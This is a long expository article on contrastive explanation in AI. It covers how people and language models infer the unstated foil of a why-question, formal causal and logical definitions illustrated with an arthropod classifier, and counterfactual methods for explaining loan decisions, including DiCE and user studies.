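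A model can agree with the majority and still score badly if it gives nearly the same answer every time. Suppose 70% of people think the foil is the air conditioning, and a model picks the air conditioning in all 50 draws. It is penalized heavily for missing the 30% who chose something else. Besch and Gerstenberg adjusted the figures so that an option the model never picked still had a probability of about 1%, but even then the model would score about 1.40. Whether giving the same answer every time is a fault depends on how the model is used. A chatbot that will address only one foil should address the most likely one, so agreement with the majority is the better measure for that use. But a chatbot that never considers the other options has no reason to check with the user, and in this example it would answer the wrong question 30% of the time.

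The models' foil choices were also only loosely connected with their own answers about what could have happened instead. Hindsight was the best single predictor for GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.1-70B, as it was for people, but it explained about half as much as it did for people. For Qwen2.5-7B it explained almost nothing. In the second analysis, no predictor did better than equal odds for any of the four models, though hindsight came closest in every case. That analysis is harsh for a model that repeats itself, because it heavily penalizes even one confident mismatch between the model's hindsight answer and its foil.

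Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that the models' choices follow probable sequences of tokens that happen to overlap with human patterns "without being functionally grounded in them". They can't establish this from their data, because they recorded which letters the models produced and didn't examine the computation behind them. They have only a weak statistical link between two sets of answers, but that is still a reason for caution. If a model picks the foil most people would pick, but for reasons unrelated to what the questioner found surprising, its success on 15 short stories may not carry over to other questions.

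The single-letter format may also have held the models back, since they couldn't write out any reasoning first. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest letting them do so in a later study. Developers have since released much stronger models than these four, but no one seems to have repeated the test on any of them.

Related work from the same year treats unstated meaning as an open problem. *PragReST* (2026) trains language models to work out what a speaker leaves unsaid by reasoning about what else the speaker might have said. It needs no human labels, because the model generates its own practice problems. It cites findings from 2023 to 2025 that language models lagged at this kind of inference despite large gains in mathematics and code. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) uses language models to supply the alternatives that a speaker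 or listener might consider. According to that paper, theories of where such alternatives come from had not produced computer models that could handle open-ended language, because finding the alternatives takes so much knowledge of the world. An explainer who has to find a foil without a list of options has much the same difficulty.

### What the assumed contrast does to an explanation

Experiments going back to the 1980s suggest that people give different explanations depending on which contrast they assume, so a wrong guess matters.

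Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argued that when a why-question doesn't state an alternative, people assume by default that the alternative is the normal case. This would explain why they blame the Challenger explosion on the faulty seals rather than the oxygen.

Hilton and Ben Slugoski had tested how much an explanation depends on the listener's own idea of what is normal. In one item, participants read that Ralph tripped over Linda while dancing, that nearly everyone trips over Linda, and that Ralph had almost always tripped over her before. They concluded that there was something special about both dancers. Another item gave the same pattern of facts about a woman who bought something at a supermarket, where nearly everyone buys something and she nearly always does. Participants said there was nothing special about her, the shop or the occasion. The difference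 had to come from what they already knew, that most dancers don't trip and most shoppers buy something.

This result also suggests why a system might guess badly even if it reasons about expectations as people do. The participants already had an idea of the normal case, which the text didn't contain.

Contrasts can also change which causes people mention when they explain physics. Beller and Bender (2015), in *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, asked people to explain why an object floats in a liquid. Floating depends on the object and the liquid together, so neither is more the cause than the other. Even when nobody had supplied a contrast, 35.5% of explanations used one. Some participants also read about a second situation, formally irrelevant to the question, that drew attention to either the object or the liquid. This raised the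 share of explanations that used a contrast to 64.4%. Explanations based on the relation between object and liquid, arguably the best ones, fell from 32.9% to 19.2%.

A later study, *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* (2019), found no such effect, but its question did not directly ask participants about the difference between the two situations. The paper conjectures that a direct question would have brought the effect back. If someone asks why a stone broke the glass rather than the steel plate, the natural answer is that glass is more brittle, but if the question is only why the glass broke, people can mention the stone and the glass together. If that is right, a nearby contrast may not change an explanation unless people take the question to be about that contrast.

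The assumed foil also affects learning. Besch and Gerstenberg cite a 2017 experiment in which Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon had people explain why an item belonged to a category. The explanations tacitly contrasted that category with another, and the contrast influenced how well people learned the categories and applied them to new cases. In earlier work, Chin-Parker and Alexandra Bradner found that changing the background of a question changed the style of explanation people gave. They argued that people infer the contrast class from the context, but left open which parts of the context people use. The Sally experiment is meant to address that question.

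Focusing on one contrast can hinder learning, according to *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* (Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2020). Someone who asks why Alex, rather than somebody else, ate the cake will look for differences between people and ignore differences between foods. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo gave 340 adults a task with several imperfect patterns, some in who acted and others in what they acted on. The best predictions required using more than one kind of pattern. Participants who committed to one contrast were worse at finding the other patterns that predicted the outcome.

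That is an argument against always giving people the contrast they want. A doctor who keeps asking a diagnostic system why it chose one disease rather than the usual alternative may get very good at telling those two apart, but may overlook a sign that distinguishes both from a third. However, the participants in the study were producing explanations themselves, and reading someone else's may narrow attention less.

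### Saying the foil out loud

Besch and Gerstenberg's participants chose from three foils that the experimenters had written. This removes most of the problem described in the previous section, because nobody had to find the air conditioning among the countless other things Sally might have done. Besch and Gerstenberg propose letting people produce their own foils, and they cite work on open-ended decisions, in which the first options people think of tend to be good and similar to each other, while later ones are worse and more varied. If foils come to mind in the same way, an explainer may need to consider only a handful. But an experiment with three preset foils can't show whether that handful would include the one a questioner had in mind.

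The instruction to assume shared knowledge also made the task easier than real conversation, since someone who asks an AI system a question rarely knows what the system knows. Besch and Gerstenberg want to vary the questioner's beliefs in future experiments. They also suggest that explainers may favour foils they can say something coherent about. If a chatbot did this, the user would find it hard to notice, because they would get a fluent answer to a slightly different question.

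Their questions also came as text, without the vocal stress that often reveals the foil, though writing has some substitutes. Hilton describes an experiment by Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford in which people completed sentences about members of parliament (MPs) and a party. After "A few of the MPs went to the party because", people gave reasons for going, such as still being in town. After "Few of the MPs went to the party because", they gave reasons for staying away, such as the party being boring. The two phrases can describe the same number of MPs. A system could use clues like this in a typed question, but a bare "Why did you say that?" contains none.

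Besch and Gerstenberg advise that chatbot users may need to state the foil explicitly. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021) had already reached a similar position from the engineering side. It found open-ended why-questions too hard for software agents working on morally difficult tasks, because the agents couldn't accurately infer the foil. It names three situations in which a contrastive explanation is still possible: only two decisions are available, the foil never changes, or the person has time to state it. Some newer systems are designed to predict the foil from information about the user instead.

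It makes sense to ask users to state the foil, and they can do so easily when they know what they expected. This works less well for someone who only feels that an answer is odd. On the hindsight account, a questioner may not have had a definite alternative in mind until the outcome appeared, and some users may still not have one when they start typing. Offering these users two or three likely foils would help if the right one is among them. The options helped the participants in the experiment in much the same way.

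Even when the user states the foil, van Fraassen's relevance relation, the kind of explanation wanted, is still open. Joo, Yousif and Keil point out in *Implicit questions shape information preferences* that "why" can mean "how" or "for what purpose". A user who asks why an assistant emailed a client rather than phoning may therefore want to know which instruction led to the email, or what the email was supposed to achieve.

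## Why an image is labelled a beetle and not a spider, in formal terms

Even when a questioner states a foil, the explainer has to know which answers are correct for it. Lipton's difference condition describes those answers in words. Miller's 2021 paper, *Contrastive Explanation*, defines the condition formally and applies it to an imaginary classifier from his earlier survey. The classifier labels images of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, by checking five features against a table. The last column of the table below gives the number of features on which each animal differs from a beetle.

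| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings | Differences from beetle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 | |
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 | 4 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 | 3 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 | 1 |

An image that matches none of the rows gets the label "unknown".

### Causes in a structural causal model

A structural causal model has exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values come from the model's equations. In Miller's model of the classifier, the animal in the picture is exogenous. It determines the five features, and the features determine the label.

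An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting the number of legs to eight for an image of a beetle changes the label to "unknown", because no row of the table has eight legs and two wings.

In nature, having six legs doesn't cause an animal to be a beetle, since its genes are responsible for both. In Miller's model, the features determine the label because that is how the classifier works. An explanation drawn from the model is therefore about the classifier, not about beetles.

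The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used interventions to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. In the version that Miller uses, something is an actual cause of an event if it meets three conditions:

1. The cause and the event both occurred.
2. Some other values of the cause's variables would have prevented the event, if necessary with certain other variables held at their actual values.
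3. No smaller part of the cause meets the first two conditions.

The second condition allows for backup causes. Miller gives the example of a man whose remote control would have unlocked the car if his wife had not already unlocked it with the key. Without her key, the car would have ended up unlocked anyway, so a simple before-and-after test wouldn't count the key as a cause. But the remote didn't actually unlock the car. If the test holds that fact fixed, the car stays locked without the key, so the key counts as a cause.

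Halpern and Pearl's original definition, in *Causes and Explanations*, also allowed the test to set the other variables to values they didn't have. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) allows them to be held only at their actual values, which makes the definition stricter.

The third condition removes unnecessary parts from a cause, but several parts can remain. Miller extends the classifier with a check that compares its label with one added by a person. An image passes if the two labels agree or if either is unknown. Suppose an image shows a spider with only seven legs, so the classifier's label is "unknown", and nobody has labelled it by hand. Adding only the eighth leg or only a label wouldn't make the image fail, but adding both could. The cause of the pass is therefore the leg count and the missing label together.

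### One image, several foils

Suppose the classifier labels an image "beetle". Each of the five features is an actual cause of that label, because changing any one of them would change the label. The full explanation is therefore that the animal has six legs, no stinger, two eyes, compound eyes and two wings.

Under Miller's definition, an answer to why the label is "beetle" *rather than "spider"* consists of pairs of values. The first value in each pair must have helped to cause the fact, "beetle". The second must be a value of the same variable that would help to cause the foil, "spider", in some situation the model allows. The two values must differ (the difference condition), and the answer must include as many variables as meet these requirements.

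The leg count belongs in the contrastive explanation because six legs helped to cause "beetle" and eight would help to cause "spider". Three other features belong for the same reason. The lack of a stinger does not, because both labels require it. The explanation is therefore that the animal has six legs rather than eight, two eyes rather than eight, compound rather than non-compound eyes, and two wings rather than none.

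The explanation against the foil "spider" cites four features, only one fewer than the full explanation. If we count both values in each pair, it is longer, with eight items against five. A contrastive explanation is short when the foil resembles the fact. If the foil is "bee", the explanation cites the missing stinger, the eyes and the wings. If the foil is "fly", it cites only that the animal has two eyes rather than five. If the foil is simply "not a beetle", the explanation needs all five features, as we would expect from Lipton's argument about "rather than not".

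Lipton pointed out that a foil also lets the explainer answer without knowing all the causes. In Miller's example, an explainer who can see only the number of wings can satisfactorily explain why an image was labelled "bee" rather than "fly" by saying that the insect has four wings rather than two. The same explainer couldn't fully explain the label "bee", because that requires all five features. Miller uses this case against Temple's view that explaining "P rather than Q" is just explaining "P and not-Q".

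Some foils have no contrastive explanation. In a dialogue Miller invented for his survey, a person asks the program why it didn't label an image "octopus", and it replies that it only classifies arthropods. No setting of the variables would produce that label, so there is no difference to cite. The definition excludes such foils, and the explainer should just point out that the label was impossible.

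The same dialogue includes the question of why an image was labelled "spider" instead of "beetle". The program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. This is correct, but it gives only one of four differences, and changing the leg count alone would produce the label "unknown". Under Miller's definition, the leg count belongs in the answer, but the definition does not rank it above the eyes or the wings. A program that gives only one difference therefore needs a further rule for choosing it, perhaps based on what is unusual.

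### Checking the definition

Miller acknowledges that nobody can prove such a definition correct, so he tests it against conditions that the philosopher Germund Hesslow had proposed. Suppose one barn burned down after someone dropped a cigarette in the hay, while other barns survived. The cigarette explains the difference because it would have burned the other barns too, and this barn would have survived without it. Oxygen fails the first condition because the other barns had oxygen and didn't burn.

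Miller's counterpart is a theorem that making all the cited changes turns the fact (here, the label "beetle") into the foil ("spider"). If the beetle is changed to have eight legs, eight eyes, no compound eyes and no wings, the classifier labels it "spider".

The definition doesn't work for the seven-legged spider if the foil is "beetle". Only the leg count causes the label "unknown", because a spider with eight legs would have got a label and no other correction would help. The definition therefore cites only the difference between seven legs and six. But an animal with six legs, eight eyes and no wings would still be labelled "unknown". The theorem's proof doesn't account for features that matter to the foil but didn't cause the fact. Miller's definition of an explanation, as opposed to a cause, avoids the problem because it uses sufficient causes, which need to meet only the first two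 of Halpern and Pearl's conditions, and so it includes the eyes and wings.

One of the paper's worked answers also contains an error. To explain why the unlabelled seven-legged spider passed the check rather than failing it, Miller contrasts it with an eight-legged spider that someone has labelled "spider". That label is correct, so that image would pass too. For the contrast to work, the handwritten label must be wrong, such as "beetle". These errors are small, and readers can find them only because the definition is exact enough to check.

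### What the questioner already knows

Halpern and Pearl define an explanation, unlike a cause, relative to what the listener knows. They represent this knowledge as the set of situations the listener considers possible. An explanation has to rule out some of these situations, so it can't consist only of things the listener already knew.

Miller uses this for contrastive explanations. Suppose a user knows that the seven-legged animal in the image has eight eyes and no stinger, but hasn't counted its legs. If the user asks why the label is "unknown" rather than "spider", the explanation is that the animal has seven legs rather than eight.

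Oddly, this requirement leaves nothing to explain to anyone who knows the table and sees the label "beetle", because they can work out all five features. Miller accepts a similar result for an automated planner, where the questioner could have deduced the missing fact from the goals and the chosen action. This treats people as if they had drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. They haven't, so a person who has the table in a manual may still want to be told about the legs.

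More realistically, the user doesn't know how the system works. Miller's general definition covers this case by also including a rule in the explanation. The user would learn that beetles have six legs and spiders have eight, and that this animal has six. This answer is longer, but without the rule, the leg count would mean little to someone who had never seen the table.

### The same question about two occasions

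Miller's second kind of question, the bi-factual question, compares two outcomes that both occurred. A user may ask why the classifier labelled this image "beetle" but yesterday's image "spider". The definition is the same except that the second value in each pair must have helped to cause what happened on the other occasion. The explainer no longer has to search for a hypothetical situation that would have produced the foil, because yesterday's image is available.

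For a typical beetle and a typical spider, the answer is the same four differences as before. But bi-factual questions also cover cases that "rather than" questions can't, because the two outcomes don't conflict. For example, a user may want to know why two very different images got the same label.

The system may also have changed between the two occasions. Suppose a photo of a beetle shows only five legs because a leaf hides the sixth. Last month the classifier labelled it "unknown", and today, after an update that tolerates one missing leg, it labels the same photo "beetle". None of the features differ. Miller's general definition allows an explanation to cite a changed equation, which here is the new rule about legs.

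Miller knew of no earlier work in explainable AI on bi-factual questions, although there was some demand for it. He cites a 2019 study by Danding Wang and colleagues in which some intensive-care clinicians wanted a diagnostic system to show them past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. Bi-factual questions also help when foils are hard to guess, because users can specify the contrast by pointing to another case instead of describing it.

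*Can You Tell the Difference?* (2025) addresses this kind of question for databases that contain facts about individuals and rules for classifying them. Given one individual who belongs to a class and another who doesn't, its method separates what the two have in common from what is true only of the first. If giving the second individual the missing properties would contradict a recorded fact, such as that this person is a postdoc, the method also lists the facts that would have to be removed.

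### A logical definition of "why P but not Q"

*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines contrastive explanations without causal equations. It describes each case as a set of true-or-false statements and each label as a formula that is true of exactly the cases with that label.

Their basic problem compares two cases. In the first, P is true and Q is false. In the second, Q is true and P is false. An answer has three parts, D, D′ and C. D and C must both be true of the first case and together guarantee that P is true and Q is false. D′ and C must both be true of the second case and together guarantee that Q is true and P is false. So D and D′ state the differences between the cases, and C states the context they share.

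The minimal answer is the one with the smallest total size, which is the number of times basic statements such as "has a stinger" appear in its three parts. If several answers tie for smallest, the minimal one is the one with the largest C. This tie-break keeps anything true of both cases out of D, because moving it into C would make C larger without making the answer longer. Geibinger and colleagues prove that everything left in D is a real difference.

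If each feature value counts as one statement, D contains the beetle's four distinctive values, D′ contains the spider's four, and C contains the missing stinger, for a total of nine. With "fly" as the foil, D and D′ contain one value each and C contains four, for a total of six. Miller's definition would leave out C. Geibinger and colleagues keep it because the differences alone don't guarantee the label. In their example, "cannot fly" doesn't help distinguish a cat from a dog, but it may be needed to distinguish both from a crow.

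When there is only one actual case, the explainer has to construct the other, and can do so in two ways. Geibinger and colleagues illustrate them with a bird that a classifier has labelled "pelican". A bird with a pouch under its beak is a pelican. A seagull has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or a white body with webbed feet. This bird is large and has a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing. Someone asks why it isn't a seagull.

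One method finds the smallest change to the bird that would make it a seagull, which is making it small and removing its pouch. The other method finds the shortest reasons: this bird is a pelican because it has a pouch, and a small bird with no pouch and a grey wing would be a seagull. This second answer has a size of four. Using the white body and webbed feet instead of the grey wing would give a size of five, so the method uses the grey wing, even though this bird doesn't have one and would have to change in three ways rather than two.

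Both answers are correct, and a user might reasonably prefer either. The first stays closer to the actual bird, but the user learns more about the labels from the second. "Minimal" therefore doesn't identify a single best explanation until someone decides what to minimize. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) similarly argues that, in databases of facts and rules, the reasons for P and the reasons for Q may have nothing in common, so there is no general way to define the best contrast between them. The paper proposes several criteria for preferring one answer to another.

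### How hard it is to find a minimal answer

Geibinger and colleagues prove that most of their problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which makes them harder, as far as anyone knows, than NP-complete problems. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, such as a completed sudoku on a very large grid, can be checked quickly. For the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems, even the check can be slow, because a proposed reason guarantees a label only if no combination of the unmentioned features would overturn it, and 30 unmentioned yes-or-no features have over a billion combinations. Finding the shortest reason also requires considering many proposed reasons.

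A method that was fast for every classifier would prove that P equals NP, which few computer scientists believe. This result concerns the worst case; the arthropod table is trivial, and many practical classifiers have enough structure to allow shortcuts. For questions about a single case, the proof covers only answers that are plain lists of features, and Geibinger and colleagues leave the general version open.

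Geibinger and colleagues implemented three of their definitions in answer set programming, in which one encodes a problem as rules and a solver returns the solutions, called answer sets (Mallinger, 2025, *Towards Implementing Contrastive Explanations*). Their rules generate the three parts of an explanation, check that they guarantee the right labels, and favour short explanations. Mallinger tested a related method for explaining the output of answer set programs themselves and found it worked well on small to medium-sized problems.

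In three small test cases, Geibinger and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify through a series of yes-or-no questions, on standard datasets of irises, wines and glass fragments. The trees were three or four questions deep. For the glass fragment, the method for finding the shortest reasons gave an answer of size five, while the method for finding the smallest change gave one of size nine. The first answer was smaller because it could leave out features that made no difference to either label.

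The iris was a versicolor, and the foil was another species, virginica. The program's answer was that the petal was between 2.45 and 4.75 cm long and at most 1.65 cm wide, and that a wider petal would have made the flower a virginica. In their closing discussion, Geibinger and colleagues write that a *longer* petal would have made it a virginica, but according to their own formulas, lengthening the petal alone would have left it a versicolor. The error was in the English summary, not the program's answer, and any system that translates formal explanations into ordinary language could introduce similar errors.

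They conclude that the explanations are useful, but neither they nor Miller tested any on users.

### A model and a foil

Both accounts assume a model whose variables the questioner understands. In the arthropod example, someone has already turned the image into counts of legs, eyes and wings. A real image classifier starts from pixels, often 224 × 224 of them with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. Its network is a set of equations, so it qualifies as a structural causal model and Miller's definition would apply, but the explanation would be a list of pixel values. An explanation could refer to legs instead, but the network may never have counted them. In that case, the explanation would satisfy the definition for an invented model without being faithful to the real one.

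Some researchers avoid this by building the system differently. *A Logic-based Approach to Contrastive Explainability for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* describes a program that answers questions about pictures in two stages. A neural network recognizes what is in the picture, and logical rules then work out the answer. Because the rules are readable, they can be used to explain why the second stage produced one answer and not another. They can't be used to explain mistakes in the first stage, such as the network recognizing a cube as a ball.

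*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) loosens the assumption in another way, by extending Halpern and Pearl's definitions to models without structural equations. Such a model must still determine what would have happened if things had been different.

Every definition here also assumes that the foil is known, because it takes the foil as an input. Miller further assumes that the explainer already knows the complete explanation and only has to communicate it. If a user types "Why is this a beetle?" without naming a foil, none of these methods can start. With four labels, a program could print all three contrasts, but a language model has far too many foils for that. Using the nearest alternative as the foil would at least produce an answer, which for the beetle would be the contrast with a fly.

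If the program guesses wrongly which label the user expected, the user could easily miss the mistake. Suppose the user expected "fly" and the program explains why the label isn't "spider". Three of the four differences it cites, the six legs, the compound eyes and the two wings, also apply to a fly. The fourth is that the animal has two eyes rather than eight, but the explanation doesn't mention that a fly would have five.

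## Why a loan was refused, answered by the nearest alternative

An applicant who asks why a bank's program refused a loan almost certainly wanted an approval, so the foil is easy to guess. But the program would have approved many other applications, and an explainer still has to choose one to compare with the refused one. Engineers usually make this choice with a formula that measures how far apart two applications are. If a system has more than two possible outputs, they often use such a formula, or the system's own ranking of its outputs, to choose the foil as well.

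### The closest application that succeeds

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this approach for people affected by automated decisions. They wanted an explanation to help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without needing to know how the program works internally. In their example, an applicant learns that she was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000.

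Their method turns the usual training procedure around. In training, the examples stay fixed while the computer adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs are right. Wachter and colleagues keep the model fixed and adjust the input. Starting from the original input x, they look for a new input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new input, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the original and new inputs. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes moving away from the original input. The number λ is the weight on the first penalty. The computer raises λ and solves the problem again until the output is close enough to y′.

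Suppose a bank scores applicants by the formula 0.5 × income − 0.8 × debt, with both amounts in tens of thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 1. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 2 scores 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is 0.6 too low. She could make up the difference by raising her income by 1.2, since 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, or by cutting her debt by 0.75, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. She could also do both, raising her income by *a* and cutting her debt by *b*, as long as 0.5*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.6. Infinitely many changes would work, and the distance measure determines which one she hears about.

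| Distance measure | Change reported to the applicant |
|---|---|
| Sum of the two changes | Cut debt by £7,500 |
| Straight-line distance | Raise income by about £3,370 and cut debt by about £5,390 |
| Sum of the two changes, each divided by how much that feature varies among applicants (incomes varying twice as much as debts) | Raise income by £12,000 |

All three answers are true of the bank's formula. Wachter and colleagues suggest the last kind of measure as a starting point. It divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values from the median, so a given change counts for less on features where people differ more. Adding up the changes, rather than squaring them as the straight-line distance does, tends to produce answers that alter only a few features.

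The choice of distance measure made a large difference in a test on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The aim was to find the nearest change that would raise one Black student's below-average prediction to average. With an unscaled straight-line distance, the exam score hardly changed but the grade average rose from 3.3 to 5.3, although American averages seldom go much above 4. With the recommended measure, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose from 28 to 33.5.

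Both answers also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network's prediction depended on race. For white students, the answers from the same network did not change race. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual explanation doesn't show that the feature was irrelevant. Similarly, an applicant who is told only to cut her debt can't infer that her income didn't count against her.

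### Foil trees

Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, start from the foil rather than from a changed input. Their method works on any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. Take the classifier's output as the fact. As the foil, take the output the user names or, if the user names none, one chosen by a rule, such as the classifier's second most likely output.
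2. Collect or generate data points, and record the classifier's output for each.
3. Train a decision tree to separate the foil from all other outputs, giving more weight to points that resemble the input.
4. Find the leaf, or end point, of the tree that the input falls into.
5. Find the nearest leaf that the tree labels as the foil, counting the questions between the two leaves.
6. Discard the questions that both leaves share, and report what remains.

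For the loan applicant, the tree might first test whether the debt is above £12,500 and, if it is, whether the income is below £52,000. She falls in the leaf for larger debts and smaller incomes. The approval leaf beside it differs only in the income test, so the explanation is that her income would have to be at least £52,000. The branch for smaller debts also has an approval leaf, but it is further away in the tree. Measuring distance in tests rather than pounds is no less arbitrary, because if the tree had tested income first, the explanation would have been about her debt instead.

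Van der Waa and colleagues tested the method on standard datasets of irises, diabetes and heart disease, with four types of classifier for each. The explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average, though the datasets had between 4 and 13 features. The trees agreed closely with the classifiers, with an average score of 0.93 out of 1, but they only imitate the classifiers, so an explanation from a foil tree can be wrong about the classifier. On the diabetes data, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil.

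The default foil can also be the wrong one. If the bank's program can also refer doubtful cases to a loan officer, referral may be the second most likely output for a refused applicant. The explanation would then tell her what could have got her a referral, when she wanted to know what could have got her the loan. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that users could state their foil, or that the system could learn from feedback which foils people want. They left this for later work and used the second most likely output in all their tests.

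### What is missing from the input

Doctors often explain a diagnosis partly by the symptoms a patient doesn't have. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. Dhurandhar and colleagues call such absent features pertinent negatives. A pertinent positive is a part of the input that would be enough by itself to produce the same output.

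To find a pertinent negative, their method adds as little as possible to the input until the output changes. The part of its formula that drives the change is

max(s − r, −κ)

where s is the classifier's score for the original output after the addition, and r is the highest score among all the other outputs. The method tries to make this quantity small, and it has nothing more to gain once another output leads by the margin κ. Other terms penalize the size of the addition. For pertinent positives the method works in the opposite direction. It looks for the smallest part of the input that still gets the original output when everything else is gone.

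In one example, a network recognized a handwritten 3. The pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5. Nobody had asked about a 5, but the foil is whichever output the smallest addition reaches, because r is the highest score among all the other outputs.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on business invoices that a network had classified as low, medium or high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a vendor who was registered with the company but sold a risky type of goods and was based in a high-risk country. The pertinent negative was that the vendor wasn't on any list of forbidden parties. This explains why the invoice wasn't classified as high risk, which the method chose as the alternative because it was nearer than low risk. An employee who had expected "low" would have learned nothing useful. Dhurandhar and colleagues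 regard choosing the nearest alternative as a strength and compare it to the way people explain. The Sally experiment gives some reason to doubt the comparison, since closeness matched people's foils much less well than hindsight expectation did.

Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices, 15 at each risk level, and accepted 90.3% of the pertinent positives and 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. Two established methods that highlight important features scored 86.6% and 88.2% on the positives. The largest gap equals fewer than two invoices, so it is weak evidence that the new method is better. The experts judged whether the features suited the classification, not whether they answered the question someone had.

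### Several answers instead of one

If the choice of a single nearest case is arbitrary, a system could offer several. Wachter and colleagues already thought that a varied set would often be more helpful than the closest case. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced a method called DiCE, which searches for a set of changed inputs at once. Each input must produce the desired output and stay near the original, and the search also favors sets whose members differ from one another.

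The bonus is the determinant of a table of similarities, where the similarity of two changed inputs is 1/(1 + the distance between them). For a set of two with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Two identical answers have a similarity of 1, so their bonus is 0. In the loan example, if we measure distance by adding up the changes, the income-only and debt-only answers are 1.95 apart, so their similarity is about 0.34 and their bonus is about 0.89. An answer that raises income by 1.2 and one that raises it by 1.1 with a small cut in debt are only 0.16 apart, so their bonus is about 0.26.

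Mothilal and colleagues score a set of answers by taking the bonus and subtracting half the average distance from the original input. Two copies of the debt-only answer would get no bonus and lose 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. A pair with one income-only and one debt-only answer would get a bonus of 0.89 and lose 0.5 × 0.975 ≈ 0.49, so DiCE would select it over the two copies. The applicant would learn that she could either earn £12,000 more or owe £7,500 less, and could choose. She could also set limits in advance, such as a maximum income, or rule out changes to some features.

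On four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail, nearly all of DiCE's answers changed the output, even when Mothilal and colleagues requested ten at a time. The answers were more varied than those of earlier methods but usually further from the original input, because making answers more varied tends to make them less close.

Mothilal and colleagues estimated how much people would learn from a set of counterfactuals by using a simple program in place of a person. The program predicted that any new applicant would get the same output as the most similar example it had been given. With at most ten counterfactuals, it imitated the original model about as well as an established explanation method that used 5,000 samples. The researchers describe this as a best case for a rational reader and acknowledge that it can't replace an experiment on people. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*,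 a 2026 review, still describes DiCE as well suited to finance and healthcare.

The stand-in also doesn't measure the effort of reading. A program can compare ten examples as easily as one, but a person who gets five versions of an eight-feature profile has 40 entries to compare with the original. *Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) notes that such a set offers useful options only if the reader understands it, and proposes that a language model explain it in words. That extra step could make the explanation unfaithful.

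There is some evidence that giving people more information isn't always better. In the experiment in *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants who saw a counterfactual together with an alterfactual, which shows changes that would make no difference to the output, were no more satisfied than those who saw only one. The paper suggests that too much information can overwhelm people. But some people interviewed for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations, asked for several suggestions to choose from, perhaps ranked. A short list that leaves out changes the user has already ruled out seems a reasonable compromise, but none of these studies tested how long it should be.

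The diverse answers in a DiCE set are also limited to one foil. The method assumes that there are only two possible outputs, so every answer is a different way to reach the same desired output.

### What people make of the answers

For years, researchers mostly judged these methods by formulas. A 2021 review by Mark Keane and colleagues found that only 21% of studies of counterfactual explanations had tested them on users. Later experiments suggest that the formulas poorly predict what people want.

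*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 20 online workers imagined being refused a loan in 20 different situations. Each time, they chose between two ways to get it approved. One was nearer by the standard measure, and the other by a measure that also included how hard the researchers thought each feature was to change. Participants chose the standard option about 64% of the time. That is better than chance, but the other measure was a weak comparison because many participants disagreed with the researchers about which changes were hard. For example, one participant would rather have moved from a private-sector job to a government job than asked for a smaller loan.

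In the main study, Choudhury and colleagues interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first session, each person made 25 choices, which the researchers used to estimate how hard that person found it to change each feature. In the second, participants chose between the nearest option by the standard measure and the nearest option by a measure weighted with their own estimates. They picked the personal option 80.2% of the time. In the loan example, cutting debt is no longer the nearest alternative if the applicant finds paying off a pound of debt more than 1.6 times as hard as earning an extra pound.

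Participants also had limits. One couldn't realistically raise their income by more than 20%, which would rule out the £12,000 rise in the loan example, 30% of the applicant's income. Rounding the figures made no difference. A model that first discarded options beyond a person's limits and then picked the nearest by personal weights predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly. But Choudhury and colleagues developed the model from the same study, so it may do worse on new people. The loans were also imaginary, and people repaying real debts may choose differently.

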